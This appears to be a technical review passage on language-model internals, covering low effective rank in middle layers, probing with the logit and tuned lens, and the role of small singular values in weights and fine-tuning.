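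### Does a low effective dimension help or harm?

A low rank does not by itself show whether a model can use context. Llama 3 8B predicts text well although the effective rank of its middle layers is below 1.2. The networks that Hofmann and Mäder collapsed had a similarly low stable rank and could no longer use context. In Llama, one token vector with a large norm dominates the spectrum, but the other tokens still differ from one another.

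Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless argue that the compressed middle layers help with some tasks. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors from each layer of five models, using multiple-choice questions and a sentiment dataset. They also ran the 32 tests that Skean and colleagues used. Performance peaked at 25–75% of the depth, at 10–20% better than in early or late layers.

Text prediction followed a different curve. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues got predictions from a middle layer by passing its vectors straight to the model's output step, a technique called the logit lens. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 in the last. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, measured the same way, stayed roughly flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply.

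They conclude that classification benefits from compression because it needs only a few broad features of the text, while text prediction needs the detail that returns when the spectrum broadens. The curves fit this account but don't establish it, because many other things change with depth. Middle layers come late enough to combine information from across the text, but they are less specialised in choosing the next token than the last layers. Classifiers would then do best in the middle even if the spectrum stayed flat throughout.

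Delisle and Tan's classification results are evidence against a direct benefit from the dominant direction. If this direction made the middle layers easier to classify from, removing it should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy barely changed. The representations also use the directions outside PC1 much more evenly than the entropy of the whole matrix suggests, so a classifier has more than a one-dimensional summary of the text to work with.

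The long token may still help indirectly. It creates attention sinks, which limit mixing between tokens, and this could preserve useful information in the other vectors. Deleting PC1 just before the classifier can't test that. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the long token inside running models, but they tracked entropy, sinks and vector lengths, not task performance. Even a fall in accuracy would be ambiguous, since the edit disrupts a network that learned to rely on the token. A cleaner test would compare the layers of two models trained from scratch, one with massive activations and one without. If the middle layers performed best in both models, compression could not be the reason.

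The two curves also come from different ways of reading a layer. The classifiers are trained on each layer's own vectors, while the logit lens applies the model's output step, which was trained to read only the last layer. A middle layer could contain the answer in a form that the output step can't use. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the multiple-choice tests in three models with the tuned lens, which learns a separate linear translation for each layer, and found no meaningful difference.

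### Small singular values of the weights

Small singular values also matter in weight matrices. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the singular values of the weights in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur range for random matrices, and treated values outside that range as signs of learning.

In a square random matrix, the range of singular values starts at zero, so none can fall below it. The first matrix in BERT's MLP is 768 by 3,072, and its random range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times a common scale. Training pushed some of its singular values above this range and others below it. Pythia's MLP matrices also had outliers at both ends, but the attention output matrices mostly stayed within the random range.

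Staats and colleagues then asked whether the outliers correspond to directions in the activations. Each singular value of a weight matrix has an input direction, which they compared with the principal components of the layer's inputs. For the outliers at both ends of the spectrum of BERT's matrix, the best match had a cosine above 0.5. A random direction's best match among all 768 components would typically be about 0.12. They recorded only the best match, so the comparison doesn't show whether a weight direction matches PC1 or a minor component.

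A small singular value of a weight matrix can matter because a layer's output depends on both the weights and the input. Suppose the inputs vary by 10 units along a direction with a singular value of 0.2, and by 1 unit along another with a singular value of 1. The first direction adds 2 units of variation to the output and the second adds 1, so removing the smaller singular value changes the output more.

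Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia by size, divided them into ten equal groups, and set one group at a time to zero to measure the effect on predictions. Removing the largest tenth always did a lot of damage. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the groups in between.

In one Pythia layer, directions with large singular values already matched the activations after 1,000 training steps, around when long first-token vectors appear, but directions with the smallest singular values matched them only in the later stages of training.

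Staats and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning makes small singular values important is less well supported. When they removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, accuracy barely changed. When they removed the values after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. But the model could adjust its remaining weights to make up for the loss only when they removed the values first. The Pythia results also show that small values can matter without fine-tuning. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

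*Shortcuts in the Tail*, a 2026 paper, removes the small singular values from the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this made classification less reliant on misleading cues in the training data and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above because the two results concern different matrices. Removing small singular values from the weights themselves can destroy something the model learned in pretraining, while removing them from the difference only undoes part of the fine-tuning.
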